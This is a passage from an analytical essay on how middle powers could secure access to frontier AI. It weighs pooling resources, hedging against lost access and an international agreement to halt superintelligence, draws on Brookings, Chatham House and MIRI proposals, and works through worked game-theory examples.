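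**Sharing** is the strategy Brookings prefers, in a form it calls "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing power, and each keep control over how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies are less entrenched and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. China is already strong in this field, with 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024.

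Cost is the main difficulty. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The European Union's plan for large AI computing centers includes up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes to raise another €20 billion from private investors.

Brookings therefore wants governments to act as customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and half a percent of that would match the public money for the computing centers. This would avoid a fight over new taxes or joint borrowing, but hospitals and railways could end up with European systems that cost more or work less well than American ones.

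Governments also have to agree on who gets the work. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had launch customers and clear responsibility for building aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no competitor to the American companies. Even a successful project might depend on the United States. Noetra, the Japanese effort that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

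**Hedging** means relying on a foreign supplier while preparing to lose access. Full independence is unrealistic, so a country might keep a second supplier ready or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Suppose access to the best models is worth 100 a year to a country, a downloaded model is worth 70, and having no model is worth 0. If there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing access for the whole year, the expected annual loss is 10 without a backup and 3 with the downloaded model, so the country should be willing to pay up to 7 a year to keep that backup ready.

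That works for office software but is less convincing for cyber defense. If attackers have the newest model, an older one may be worth only 20 to the defender, which makes the backup worth only 2 a year. Chatham House adds that combining many suppliers takes expertise and may make all of them suspicious, though it thinks Japan and Singapore can manage this. Singapore's new license requirement may be a result of its flexibility, but Chinese companies' use of chips through Singapore explains it at least as well.

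### Could there be a bargain like the nuclear one?

In an AI version of the nonproliferation bargain, weaker states would agree not to develop dangerous AI, as allies agree not to build nuclear weapons, in return for access to safe systems, protection from dangerous ones, and a say in the rules. No such bargain exists. The most detailed draft of something similar is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt the advance of AI until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

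According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would ban any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require monitoring above 10²², and cover any cluster with more computing power than about 16 H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while the 750 chips in the American export rule would need less than six weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to track far smaller clusters than export officials do now.

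Under the draft agreement, members could keep using existing AI, but all of them, including the superpowers, would have to stop developing more advanced AI. This is fairer to weaker states than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. However, the draft gives weaker states much less of a voice, because only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first. Countries such as the Netherlands and Japan might be able to bargain for a seat, since the agreement depends on controlling chip production.

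#### MIRI's defensive coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime coalition. Britain and the Soviet Union set aside their hostility to fight Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that the United States and China could do the same if they came to see superintelligence as an equally serious danger. It contrasts such coalitions with NATO, which tries to deter an attack. Some governments or companies may want superintelligence so much that no threat would deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible to build.

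The historical cases show that rivals can cooperate under extreme pressure, but in most of them the enemy was already fighting at least one member. The Soviet Union joined Britain's side only after Germany invaded Soviet territory. MIRI concedes that superintelligence may not look like a clear or external threat, and expects the danger to become clearer over time. Waiting until it does would leave less time to act. A successful halt would also prevent the emergence of evidence that might keep members committed, and MIRI says coalitions last only as long as the threat they face.

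Another objection is that countries outside the agreement would build superintelligence anyway. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter or detect such projects even if some countries didn't join. This answer is persuasive while frontier AI needs huge numbers of scarce chips, but becomes less so as better algorithms reduce the number needed.

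#### A coalition without the superpowers

Under a different plan, middle powers would start without either superpower. Their agreement would take effect once members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement continued dangerous research, members would move on to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defense. They would impose each penalty together so that no member faced retaliation alone. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join, leaving the other isolated.

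Leicht discusses a plan of this kind by two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI. He says they are honest about what it would require, but calls it politically impossible. Members would stake everything on the plan with no way to back out, and each would gain a great deal by defecting.

Suppose a coalition of ten countries lowers the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, and each member values avoiding the disaster at 100. The coalition is then worth 10 to each member. Each member loses 3 to American retaliation, so all are better off than with no coalition. But if one ordinary member leaves and the reduction falls only to 9 points, that member loses 1 but avoids the 3 from retaliation. The other ordinary members have the same incentive to leave. If instead the Netherlands left and the reduction fell to 2 points, it would lose 8 to avoid losing 3, so it would stay unless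 Washington offered it more than 5 to leave. The members that contribute most to the coalition therefore have the strongest reason to stay, and can expect the most pressure to leave.

Supporters suggest heavy penalties for defectors. In the example, a penalty above 2 would keep an ordinary member in, but the others would have to impose it while facing American retaliation themselves. Supporters also accept that timing is critical, because a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may put up with even total economic isolation.

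Leicht would rather see middle powers protect themselves against criminals who use AI and against losing jobs and tax revenue to American companies. This is far more achievable, and governments could justify it by national interest. These protections would not help much if a superpower lost control of its AI, so Leicht's argument depends on the coalition being unworkable, not on that danger being small.

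### Where the comparison fails

An ally learns whether its guarantee is good only if someone attacks, but a country that relies on a foreign AI supplier can judge it by daily experience, because the country finds out within minutes if a model stops working. Daily use also deepens dependence, however. Brookings points out that switching gets harder every year as data accumulates in the supplier's systems and workers learn skills that apply only to those systems.

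Companies also control much of the access to frontier AI. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, but Anthropic chose who got Mythos Preview before the government intervened. A middle power has to satisfy both the company and the company's home government, and their interests may differ. The company generally wants more customers, which may help an ally, but no voter or treaty partner can hold it to a promise of protection.

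A supplier can also withdraw access gradually, for example by releasing new models abroad six months late, lowering usage limits or taking longer to process chip licenses. A patron that fails to defend an ally under attack publicly breaks its promise, so *a*, the penalty for breaking a promise in the simple model of a guarantee, is high. For a supplier, the penalty for each small delay in access may be almost zero.

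No general treaty obliges the United States or China to share frontier AI. Chatham House recommends that aligned countries negotiate agreements that guarantee access and state when the superpower may suspend it. Such an agreement would raise *a*, but if Reiter's findings about alliance treaties apply, Washington would insist on an escape clause, probably an exception for national security, the ground on which it cut off foreign users in June.
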